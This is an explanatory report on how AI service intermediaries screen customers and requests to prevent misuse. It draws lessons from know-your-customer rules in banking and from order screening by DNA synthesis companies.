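# Screening customers and requests at AI service intermediaries to prevent misuse

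## AI service intermediaries and the two kinds of screening

An AI service intermediary is a business that stands between an AI model and its end user and can refuse service. Few people who use a powerful model run it themselves. They use an app or a website, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and another company's computers produce the answer. These services include the model developer's own API; cloud marketplaces, where a cloud computing company offers models from many developers; routers, which give a customer many models through one account; resellers, which buy access to a model and sell it on; apps built on somebody else's model; and sites that generate images, voices or protein designs.

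Because these businesses can refuse service, they can try to prevent misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A business can look for misuse by checking the customer or the request. Both practices are older than AI chatbots. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and companies that make DNA to order have long examined what their customers order.

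### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer pays for a small coding app and asks it to look for security holes in a piece of software. The app's maker has no model of its own, so it sends the request to a router, which passes it to a cloud marketplace, where a model from a developer such as Anthropic writes the answer. Many real requests skip a stage or two, and one company can fill several roles, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, points out. The longer path is a useful example because each business on it knows something different.

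The app's maker has the most direct contact with the programmer. It has the log-in, the payment details if the programmer pays, and the whole conversation. It can reject a question before sending it anywhere, or close the account. How much it knows about the programmer depends on what it chose to ask. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises app builders to make users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or an ID card reduces risk further. This is only advice, and an app that offers a free preview without a log-in may know nothing about a visitor beyond the current browsing session.

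The router's customer is the app, so the router has the app's account and payment details but no direct knowledge of the programmer. Prompts and answers pass through the router's systems. OpenRouter, one such service, stores neither by default, though it keeps metadata such as the length of each request and the time the answer took. It lists exceptions to this default. It screens all traffic in transit for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags. For certain models, either OpenRouter or the company running the model may keep prompts and answers to prevent abuse.

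The router depends on the app to tell end users apart. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that an app can attach a stable code to each user's requests. OpenRouter incorporates the code into a hashed identity, a scrambled string that does not reveal the original, before sending it onward. If the app attaches no code, all its users share one identity further up the chain, so a block triggered by one user can cut off all of them.

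At the cloud marketplace, the customer is whoever holds the cloud account, in this case the router. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a marketplace called Bedrock, where how much traffic it stores depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what its classifiers (programs that sort text by risk) have flagged. It stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, and none for some other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. AWS can email an account holder to ask about suspicious use and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply.

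Anthropic, which made the model, does not receive any of this text. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, however, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock as neutral ground between themselves and the model companies. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the sharing setting as a legacy option that no longer sends data to Anthropic, and AWS does the reviewing itself. AWS also sells a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, through which it passes customer data to Anthropic for processing. Whether Anthropic can read a customer's prompts therefore depends on which of the two products the customer bought.

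When an app connects directly to the model's developer, the developer gets the full text of each request but usually knows only the business that sent it. OpenAI sorts requests to its recent models by risk. If an organisation's traffic repeatedly scores high, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. An app can avoid this penalty on all its users by sending a "safety identifier", a hashed code for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Because it cannot tell who is behind a code, it has to ask the app to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

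Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people on its own apps, businesses on its API, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of any product built on Claude. Anthropic does not know who many of those end users are. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes this as a general feature of AI supply chains, in which each business can generally see and control only the part it manages. This makes screening awkward because the businesses closest to the users hold the facts about them, while the developer has the expertise about dangerous requests.

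### Customer screening, request screening and monitoring

Customer screening means checking, before or during service, who a customer is and whether their stated purpose is credible. In Anthropic's identity check, for example, the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or student cards.

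Request screening means checking what a customer asks for or receives, whoever the customer is. For example, if someone using an app built on an OpenAI model asks a question about chemistry, the answer may be slow to start because OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs extra checks. The user receives the answer only if it passes.

Monitoring over time means looking at a customer's activity as a series. Forty odd questions about toxins from the same account in a week might justify a closer look, even though one such question is weak evidence of misuse. For example, OpenAI sends its warning email in response to repeated high scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a newer OpenAI system that searches related activity for patterns, while the company's existing safeguards evaluate each request separately.

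Monitoring needs both of the other checks to some degree. Somebody has to judge the requests and link those judgements to a stable customer identity, or a person's requests can't be tracked once they change accounts. Monitoring can also inform access restrictions. Shah and colleagues list the two as separate safeguards, but suggest restricting a user who often sets off the monitors.

None of this amounts to "know your customer" (KYC), the duty, first set for banks, to identify customers, judge their risk and keep monitoring them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four can link requests to an authenticated account. Ansari calls this account identity and "not full regulatory KYC". A working log-in and a valid card show that somebody controls the account and can pay, but not who owns the company behind it or what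 the company wants the model for.

### Why identity matters for dual-use requests

Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful. Dual-use requests are harder to screen because they serve legitimate and harmful ends equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a defender might ask in order to fix the vulnerabilities and a thief in order to exploit them. The wording and a good answer are the same in both cases, so a service cannot rely on the text alone and ignore who the customer is.

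A business that looks only at the request therefore has to serve both people or refuse both. If it also has information about the customer, it can serve one and refuse the other. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, says it may be fine for a genuine cybersecurity firm to use AI to find weaknesses at a bank so that the bank can repair them, but an unknown entity based in North Korea should not get the same help. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply this reasoning in trusted access programmes, which loosen a model's restrictions for customers the company has verified.

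Identity is still only indirect evidence of intent. A qualified security tester can turn to crime, and a thief can steal a tester's password. Any identity check also disadvantages honest people with good reasons but poor paperwork, such as a hobbyist who maintains free software and has no employer to vouch for the work. Checking identity makes a service more likely to judge a dual-use request correctly, but how much more depends on how closely the documents it can check correspond to the purposes it cares about.

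### From computing providers to model users

Early proposals to bring KYC into AI focused on a different layer of the industry, the companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave a detailed proposal that would have the US government require cloud companies to check any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. It suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of computing operations used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so that the rule would cover only a handful of projects, and reviewing the threshold regularly.

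Above the threshold, the checks would resemble those at a bank. The cloud company would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control a company or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask broadly what the customer planned to use the computing for, and watch for use that did not match the answer. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

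Egan and Heim saw two practical advantages. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data. They can also switch off rented computing at any time, while governments cannot recall exported chips. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the weak point was verifying a customer's purpose. A customer can state any purpose, and some cloud companies sell services designed so that the provider cannot see what customers run on them.

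The scheme covered building models. Egan and Heim explicitly excluded the computing that runs finished models for users, and they accepted that some smaller models, well below any sensible threshold, already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Both gaps now matter more. Ansari argues that a model's abilities now depend heavily on what happens after training, including how long it reasons, how many attempts it makes and what tools it can use. Yet the EU's AI Act, the main law of this kind in force, sets its threshold by training computation and has no equivalent threshold for the computation used to run models.

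Screening the users of a finished model is harder than screening the customers who train models. Training customers are few, large and easy to identify, and they sign up for long jobs. A finished model receives huge numbers of requests, many of them small and generated by software. A cloud company can read the incorporation papers of a dozen AI laboratories, but no model service could do that for every subscriber.

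Checks have instead developed piecemeal, covering some users for some purposes. OpenAI introduced an ID-based check for organisations using its API in April 2025. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations but not the individual users within them. Two months later, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed giving cyber defenders earlier or fuller access than others. Defenders would apply, the developer or a third party would carry out KYC-style checks, and approved users would have to log in by secure methods and perhaps requalify at intervals. The riskiest models might be accessible only from secured terminals inside controlled buildings. The trusted access programmes of 2026 have adopted much of this design, but not the restriction to secured terminals.

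### What decides whether screening is worth having

The value of any such scheme turns on three questions: who gets through, who is wrongly stopped, and who goes elsewhere.

A malicious customer may get through screening with false documents or a request that looks ordinary. The intermediary may also be the problem. Some resellers have no permission from the developer. Shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that sell access to closed models without documenting where they get it, have little reason to pass on warnings about their own customers. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use, including identity checks and filters, and found that the underlying technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. This readiness applies to a cooperative business dealing with users of low to medium skill, where the methods could still stop many people. None of the twenty was adequate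 against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

A legitimate customer or request that screening flags or blocks is a false positive. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic tells even approved security professionals to expect some blocks on permitted work. Innocent users of an app that loses access because of one person's behaviour also count as false positives, although nobody misjudged anything they wrote. How common false positives are depends partly on the base rate, the share of all customers or requests that are malicious. If nearly everyone is honest, even a check that seldom errs can flag more honest people than dishonest ones. Screening also burdens those who pass. BlueDot Impact points to the time and money that checks take, and to the loss of privacy from tying a verified name to conversations that some people treat as therapy.

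Displacement is a blocked user's move to another service or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a service provider. A person who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't go through an app, router, marketplace or developer, so no one checks their identity or logs their requests, and there is no account to close. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the user can remove that behaviour with further training.

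Intermediaries can still screen some users of open-weight models, since many people prefer to rent the model from a hosting company, which can check them like any other customer. The checks may be lighter, however. AWS retains flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from that rule. Switching services is also harder for some users than for others. A company that has built its product around one model's quirks may find it expensive to move, while a person with a single harmful question can try another service within minutes. How much that person loses by switching depends on how much worse the best model they can reach without a check is than the one they were denied.

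## What customer checks have achieved in banking

The law has required banks to check their customers for decades, so their record shows what compulsory screening can achieve. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are one part of the law against money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owners can use it. The main US statute, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international standards and reviews how well each country follows them. FATF cannot force a government to change its laws, but it publishes lists of countries with serious failings. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) explains that a listed country can lose foreign investment and banking relationships.

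### How a bank checks a customer

When a small import company applies for a bank account, US rules require the bank to collect and verify identifying details before opening it. For a person, these are a name, address, date of birth and identification number. The evidence is usually a government document. ABA Banking Journal (2026), a bankers' trade publication, reported that US agencies said in September 2026 that a mobile driving licence can serve.

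The import company's registration papers may name only another company as its owner, so the bank has to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the import company. The bank also asks what the account is for and checks the names against official lists of people it may not serve.

The bank then rates the risk that the customer will launder money. Under what FATF calls the "risk-based approach", an importer that trades with a very corrupt country should face more questions and closer monitoring than a local bakery. *KYC in context* (2026), a paper from Moody's, which sells data for these checks, compares the FATF, EU, US and British rules. The rules are largely the same on all these steps, though the US rules are less specific about the extra checks for high-risk customers.

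Once the account is open, software monitors its transactions and flags unusual ones. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), an analyst then examines the alert and looks for an innocent explanation. If the analyst finds none, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects such reports. The US unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). US banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing about them looks wrong.

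Banks keep the records in case the police need them later. FATF's standard is to keep them for at least five years, according to *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

### The shell-company experiment

Businesses may not admit to skipping these checks, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test them for *Global Shell Games*. They approached corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. Some of these are shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but if nobody has recorded the owner's identity, the police may be unable to trace a crime past the company. Government registries rarely held this information at the time, so it mattered whether the provider had asked for it.

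In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In a second, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions kept the low-risk consultant but mentioned the identification rule, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

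A reply counted as fully compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of all replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. These figures include refusals, which count in the providers' favour. Among providers willing to sell a company, only about a third asked for certified documents.

Surprisingly, compliance was better in tax havens than in rich countries. A customer would have to approach an average of 25 providers in tax havens to get one offer of a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In a separate US sample of 1,722 providers, only ten replies asked for certified documents.

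Findley and colleagues concluded that rich countries lacked the will to enforce the rule, since poorer countries managed to. Many countries, including the United States, did not license or regulate these providers. Several that did regulate them had near-perfect records, which is the study's best evidence that identity checks can work, at least in getting businesses to ask for documents.

Many providers never replied, and some of them might have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To find out, the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of them had not stayed silent because the customer seemed risky.

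The table gives results for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

| Version of the email | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Same, mentioning the rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Same, mentioning penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Same, offering extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
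| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

The customer with obvious signs of corruption was as likely as the low-risk customer to get an offer without identification, and less likely to be asked for certified documents. Providers were more careful about possible terrorists, but still made them some offers without identification. Neither telling providers about the rule nor mentioning penalties from FATF made a significant difference. In the US sample, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, reduced offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%, apparently because providers took a domestic enforcer more seriously than FATF.

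The experiment has limits. The researchers bought nothing, so a provider that made a lax offer might have asked for documents before completing the sale. They also found the providers through Google searches, because no complete list existed.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a second round of about 5,400 approaches, made in 2020 and 2021. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the apparent decline in checking may not be real. But the results showed no sign of improvement after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. Public ownership registers, a popular reform, often relied on owners to declare themselves without proof, and the British register included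 an obviously false entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

In *Banking bad?* (2024), the same team, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, formed shell companies with different risk profiles and used them to ask internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. The banks treated high- and low-risk companies almost alike. They also responded much the same way whether a company offered them a little money or a lot, which is odd if they were weighing risk against profit. The researchers suggest that banks may simply follow routines.

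A bank can follow its compliance procedures and still leave many transactions unmonitored. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years while its programme remained adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more by outcomes and less by procedure.

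### Seizures, reports and costs

A crude measure of success is the share of criminal money that governments seize, which UNODC estimates at about 0.2%. It combined earlier studies to estimate that criminals had $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009, then compared this with the $3.1 billion that 38 countries had seized in connection with money laundering, mostly in 2010. By comparison, police seized more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine.

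Both figures used to calculate the 0.2% are unreliable. The seizure total omits many countries, and more than 80% of it came from North America. The estimate of laundered money is even less certain. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, say that no credible estimate of the total exists, globally or for any single country. But only very large errors would change the conclusion that a tiny share of laundered money is seized. If criminals laundered half as much as UNODC estimated, the seized share would still be 0.4%.

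Pol (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Anti-money laundering*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, or 0.1%, and that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount intercepted. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings not definitive. Fracassi and colleagues cite several estimates, from 0.1% to 1.1%, of the share that authorities intercept or confiscate.

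The cost figures also deserve some suspicion. Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts annual spending by financial institutions at $206 billion, while Fracassi and colleagues give a range of $200 billion to $400 billion. Both cite the same study, published by LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools. The estimates are therefore less independent than they look, though nobody seriously disputes that the costs are large.

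US financial institutions and other businesses filed more than 28.7 million reports under the Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal year 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of the law. Most were reports of large cash transactions, which do not imply suspicion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, points out that the $10,000 threshold for these reports has not changed since 1972, so inflation has steadily pushed more ordinary transactions over it. In another review, GAO (2024) counted about 167 million cash reports over ten years and found that FinCEN could reduce the number that go unused without making the system less useful to the police.

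IRS criminal investigators often consult the reports, but far fewer of their investigations start from one. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) reports that they searched the database of these filings in 94% of their cases in the previous year. Nearly 80% of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute notes that such reports started only 11.7% of IRS investigations.

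These figures are compatible because investigators usually learn of a crime in some other way and then look up the suspect. But a search may find nothing useful, and a suspect's name in a report does not show that the report helped the case. The government itself has struggled to tell whether the reports help. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) described GAO's finding that FinCEN received little data on how the police used its reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) called for better information on whether federal efforts were effective.

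The public totals are even less informative about false alerts, because they count the reports banks filed and omit the alerts analysts examined and dismissed. El Harras and Salahddine call false positives a key challenge for transaction monitoring but give no rate. Without a rate, nobody can predict from the banking record how many honest customers a similar system would flag at an AI service.

### Deterrence and the value of records

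As defenders of the system point out, low seizures alone cannot prove that it has failed. Checks may discourage some criminals and force others into slower or more expensive methods. Money that never enters a bank does not appear in seizure statistics, so a bank with perfect checks might have nothing to seize.

Fracassi and colleagues tested this reply using FATF's reviews of individual countries. Most improvements in a country's rules come during the three years of its review. FATF sets the order of its reviews well in advance, so a sudden change in crime does not prompt a review, which makes the timing somewhat like an experiment. The researchers compared each country under review with five similar countries that were not.

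Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in the reviewed countries. Over the next four years, however, the researchers found no measurable effect on human trafficking, corruption or fraud, and no measurable change in retail drug prices, overdoses or drug treatment. If tighter rules had made drug money much harder to launder, one might expect some sign of it in the drug figures.

This is evidence against a large, quick deterrent effect, but a smaller or slower one could have gone undetected. Crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short for criminals to change their habits. Better policing can also increase recorded crime even as deterrence reduces actual crime. Criminals may also move their money to a country with weaker controls, which would worsen the problem there.

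There is some evidence that enforcement changes where criminals put their money. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which tighter enforcement reduced criminal entities' bank deposits. This shows that criminal money moved out of the banks, which is useful to a bank regulator but doesn't necessarily mean that crime fell. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence and found no sign that laundering had declined or become more difficult or expensive, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

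The claim that customer checks produce records useful to investigators has better support than the claim that they keep criminals out. Nazzari and Reuter, who otherwise consider the system a failure, found that banks' reports often help investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and other criminals by corroborating evidence or adding detail. The IRS figures also suggest that investigators find the database worth searching. But this benefit comes after the crime, and nobody has measured it well enough to compare it with the costs.

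### When banks drop whole groups of customers

De-risking means cutting off a whole category of customers instead of judging each one. For example, a bank may close the accounts of charities that work in war zones, or end its dealings with banks in a particular country. The legal scholar George Pavlidis, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review, argues that overly rigid rules place heavy demands on nonprofit organisations and encourage banks to drop higher-risk clients.

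Banks have an incentive to refuse small charities that work with partners abroad. Such a charity brings a bank little profit, and checking its partners takes staff time. If one of them turns out to finance terrorism, the bank may face a fine and a scandal. Refusing the charity costs the bank almost nothing, while the charity and the people it helps bear most of the loss.

The damage can extend to whole countries. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations. Fracassi and colleagues found broader harm to legitimate business, with trade falling by an average of 3.7% in the four years after a country's review. But foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because long-term investors value a cleaner financial system.

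De-risking can coexist with the finding in *Banking bad?* that banks hardly distinguished between risky and safe applicants. The experiment tested replies to new enquiries, whereas complaints about de-risking mostly concern existing relationships and access to finance. A bank could handle enquiries carelessly and still be drastic in ending relationships or restricting access. Both would fall short of the risk-based approach, which requires banks to look at the individual customer.

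### What carries over to AI services

AI services could test their own customer checks with the method used in the shell-company experiment. For example, a model developer could hire researchers to apply for restricted access under a variety of honest and suspicious profiles, without telling its resellers' staff about the test. The results would show whether staff ask for the required evidence and whether they treat suspicious applicants differently, which published rules and counts of verified customers do not show. A business does not need a regulator's permission to test its own checks this way.

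Customer screening at AI intermediaries would need something to enforce its results. Banks have legal duties, shared blacklists, supervisors who can fine them and a government office that receives their reports. Most AI intermediaries have none of these. If a bank suspects a customer, its report can reach investigators who also hold reports from other banks. An AI service that closes an account may have no similar office to tell, and the next service may know nothing about the customer. Many banks and company providers performed poorly even with such rules, so voluntary checks at AI services should not be assumed to work.

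AI developers have one advantage over bank regulators. Thousands of firms could sell the researchers a shell company, and a customer needed to find only one that was careless. Far fewer companies make the most capable closed models, and each can set conditions for its authorised resellers and cut off those that ignore them. The advantage shrinks if customers can get a similar model elsewhere or buy access from a seller the developer does not know about.

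AI services can also learn much more about a customer's purpose than banks can. A bank has to infer what a payment was for from amounts, dates and names, while an AI service may have the full text of a conversation. That detail also makes the AI service's records far more intrusive, so a five-year retention rule would harm AI users' privacy more than it harms bank customers' privacy.

Those records would not always be as useful as a bank's. Money launderers need the financial system repeatedly, and police can sometimes freeze money long after a transfer. A fraudster who uses an AI service every day for months leaves a comparable trail, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer does not, and no one can seize the answer afterwards. For the gravest kinds of misuse, AI services would have to rely on stopping the customer beforehand, which is the use of customer checks least supported by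 evidence from banking.

AI services have less reason than banks to drop whole groups of customers, because they rarely face large fines for serving the wrong customer. A law that copied banking penalties, as some proposals for biology tools might, could lead a service to refuse all independent researchers, or everyone from certain countries, because checking them individually would cost more than they bring in. Any such law would also need to penalize wrongful refusals, or at least make them visible.

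Governments also expanded customer checks in banking for decades without agreeing on how to tell whether they worked. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the history of this system in the United States as "a largely one-way ratchet", with its aims widening and very little public debate about the trade-offs. AI services could start collecting the missing figures now: how many applicants they refuse, how many of those succeed on appeal, how many alerts their staff dismiss, and how often a report leads to an investigation.

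## What screening has achieved in DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis means building a DNA molecule from a written sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical units of DNA. A researcher enters the sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Unlike a bank, the company therefore knows exactly what each customer is buying.

Most customers want DNA for ordinary research and medicine. But a virus is essentially genetic code in a protein shell, so synthetic DNA could also help somebody build a dangerous one. Making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost microbiologists $300,000 in 2002. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from a US think tank, puts the price of the equivalent material today at under $1,000. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to expand DNA screening, wrote the guide, so they know the field well but are not neutral.

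### How a company screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory asks a DNA synthesis company for a gene from a dangerous strain of influenza, to use in vaccine research. The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US framework of 2024 asked companies to make this comparison for every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Companies could exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk.

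If the software flags the order, an employee looks into the customer. The reviewer may read the laboratory's publications, confirm that the customer works there, check sanctions lists and ask for proof that a biosafety committee approved the work. An established vaccine laboratory can easily supply this evidence, so the company ships the DNA. If the evidence doesn't support the customer's account, the company can refuse the order and report it to the authorities, such as the FBI.

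The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that every DNA synthesis company screen both customers and orders, because each check is weak without the other. As with other dual-use requests, a company cannot tell from the order alone whether it came from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker who wants the same gene. But a company with thousands of customers cannot investigate all of them in depth, and it can use the sequences they order to decide which ones to investigate closely.

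*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 framework, in its first stage, required companies to verify a customer's legitimacy only when a sequence was flagged. This saves money, but if the software misses a dangerous sequence, nobody looks closely at the customer either.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

DNA companies began screening before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the 2002 poliovirus experiment. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily, and the companies formed consortia. One of these, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), became the main body for voluntary screening. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*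 (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) says IGSC members checked their customers and compared orders of more than 200 nucleotide pairs with regulated pathogens. It also reports that there were already doubts about whether this was effective and could continue.

By 2025 the consortium had 40 members in 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. Its members share a screening protocol, a database of restricted pathogens and a form for reporting suspicious orders.

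Governments moved more slowly. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately, but the US government did not release its first guidance until 2010, and only as a voluntary best practice. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026), there have been only two rounds of federal guidance, ten years apart, with no binding way to enforce them.

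In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework that used research funding to put pressure on suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness office, describes compliance as a condition of federal life sciences funding. Researchers with this funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that followed the framework. The same rule applied to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

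*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA, so few DNA companies could ignore them. The framework also had some influence abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

The framework was weaker on verification, since companies chose their own screening software and attested to their own compliance. A stricter second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the minimum screening length to 50 nucleotides and added more kinds of dangerous sequence. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the replacement arrived 15 months after that deadline.

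### What the test purchases found

In the best-known test of screening by DNA companies, a research team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies with FBI approval. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee about the test. Although the buyer had no ties to influenza research, 36 of the companies shipped the DNA, and together they sent more than enough to make the virus.

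Membership of the consortium made little difference to whether companies in the test shipped the DNA. According to an opinion article in DC Journal, 12 of the 13 members shipped it, which implies that 24 of the 25 non-members did too. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. These numbers are too small for a precise comparison, but they are not evidence that members are much stricter.

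Such tests are controversial. IFP says that people in the field hotly debated the method of a 2025 study, which suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Several unpublished studies with industry and government reached the same general conclusion, that screening across the industry was inadequate. IFP's writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others. They say the results remain private to avoid revealing specific weaknesses, which is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check them.

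One series of tests resembled the shell-company experiment in banking. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a research group with industry members, to test companies in 2024 and 2025. The tests would vary both the customer's attributes and the riskiness of the sequence. Unlike a single count of shipped orders, this can show whether a company's sequence check, customer check or follow-up failed.

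Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Tests in 2025 found that some AI-designed sequences could get past the tools, and developers then repaired the software. Horvitz (2026) tested four repaired tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two performed robustly, and the other two improved after upgrades. IFP considers this problem less urgent than the number of companies that screen poorly or not at all.

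### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Like the 2024 framework, the policy applies through federal life sciences funding. Anyone who receives this funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and benchtop synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

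To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a government-verified screening tool. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, three years longer than the minimum that international standards set for banks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, will write the screening and verification standards. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. NIST will red-team both the screening tools and the suppliers, testing them as an adversary would, so a company will no longer qualify just by declaring that it screens.

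The policy also changes who reports suspicious orders. The 2024 framework left reporting to the supplier, which may not want to report a paying customer. The verified screener must now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and the supplier must report any concerns it cannot resolve.

Benchtop synthesizers need a different solution because a laboratory that owns one doesn't have to send each order to a company. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

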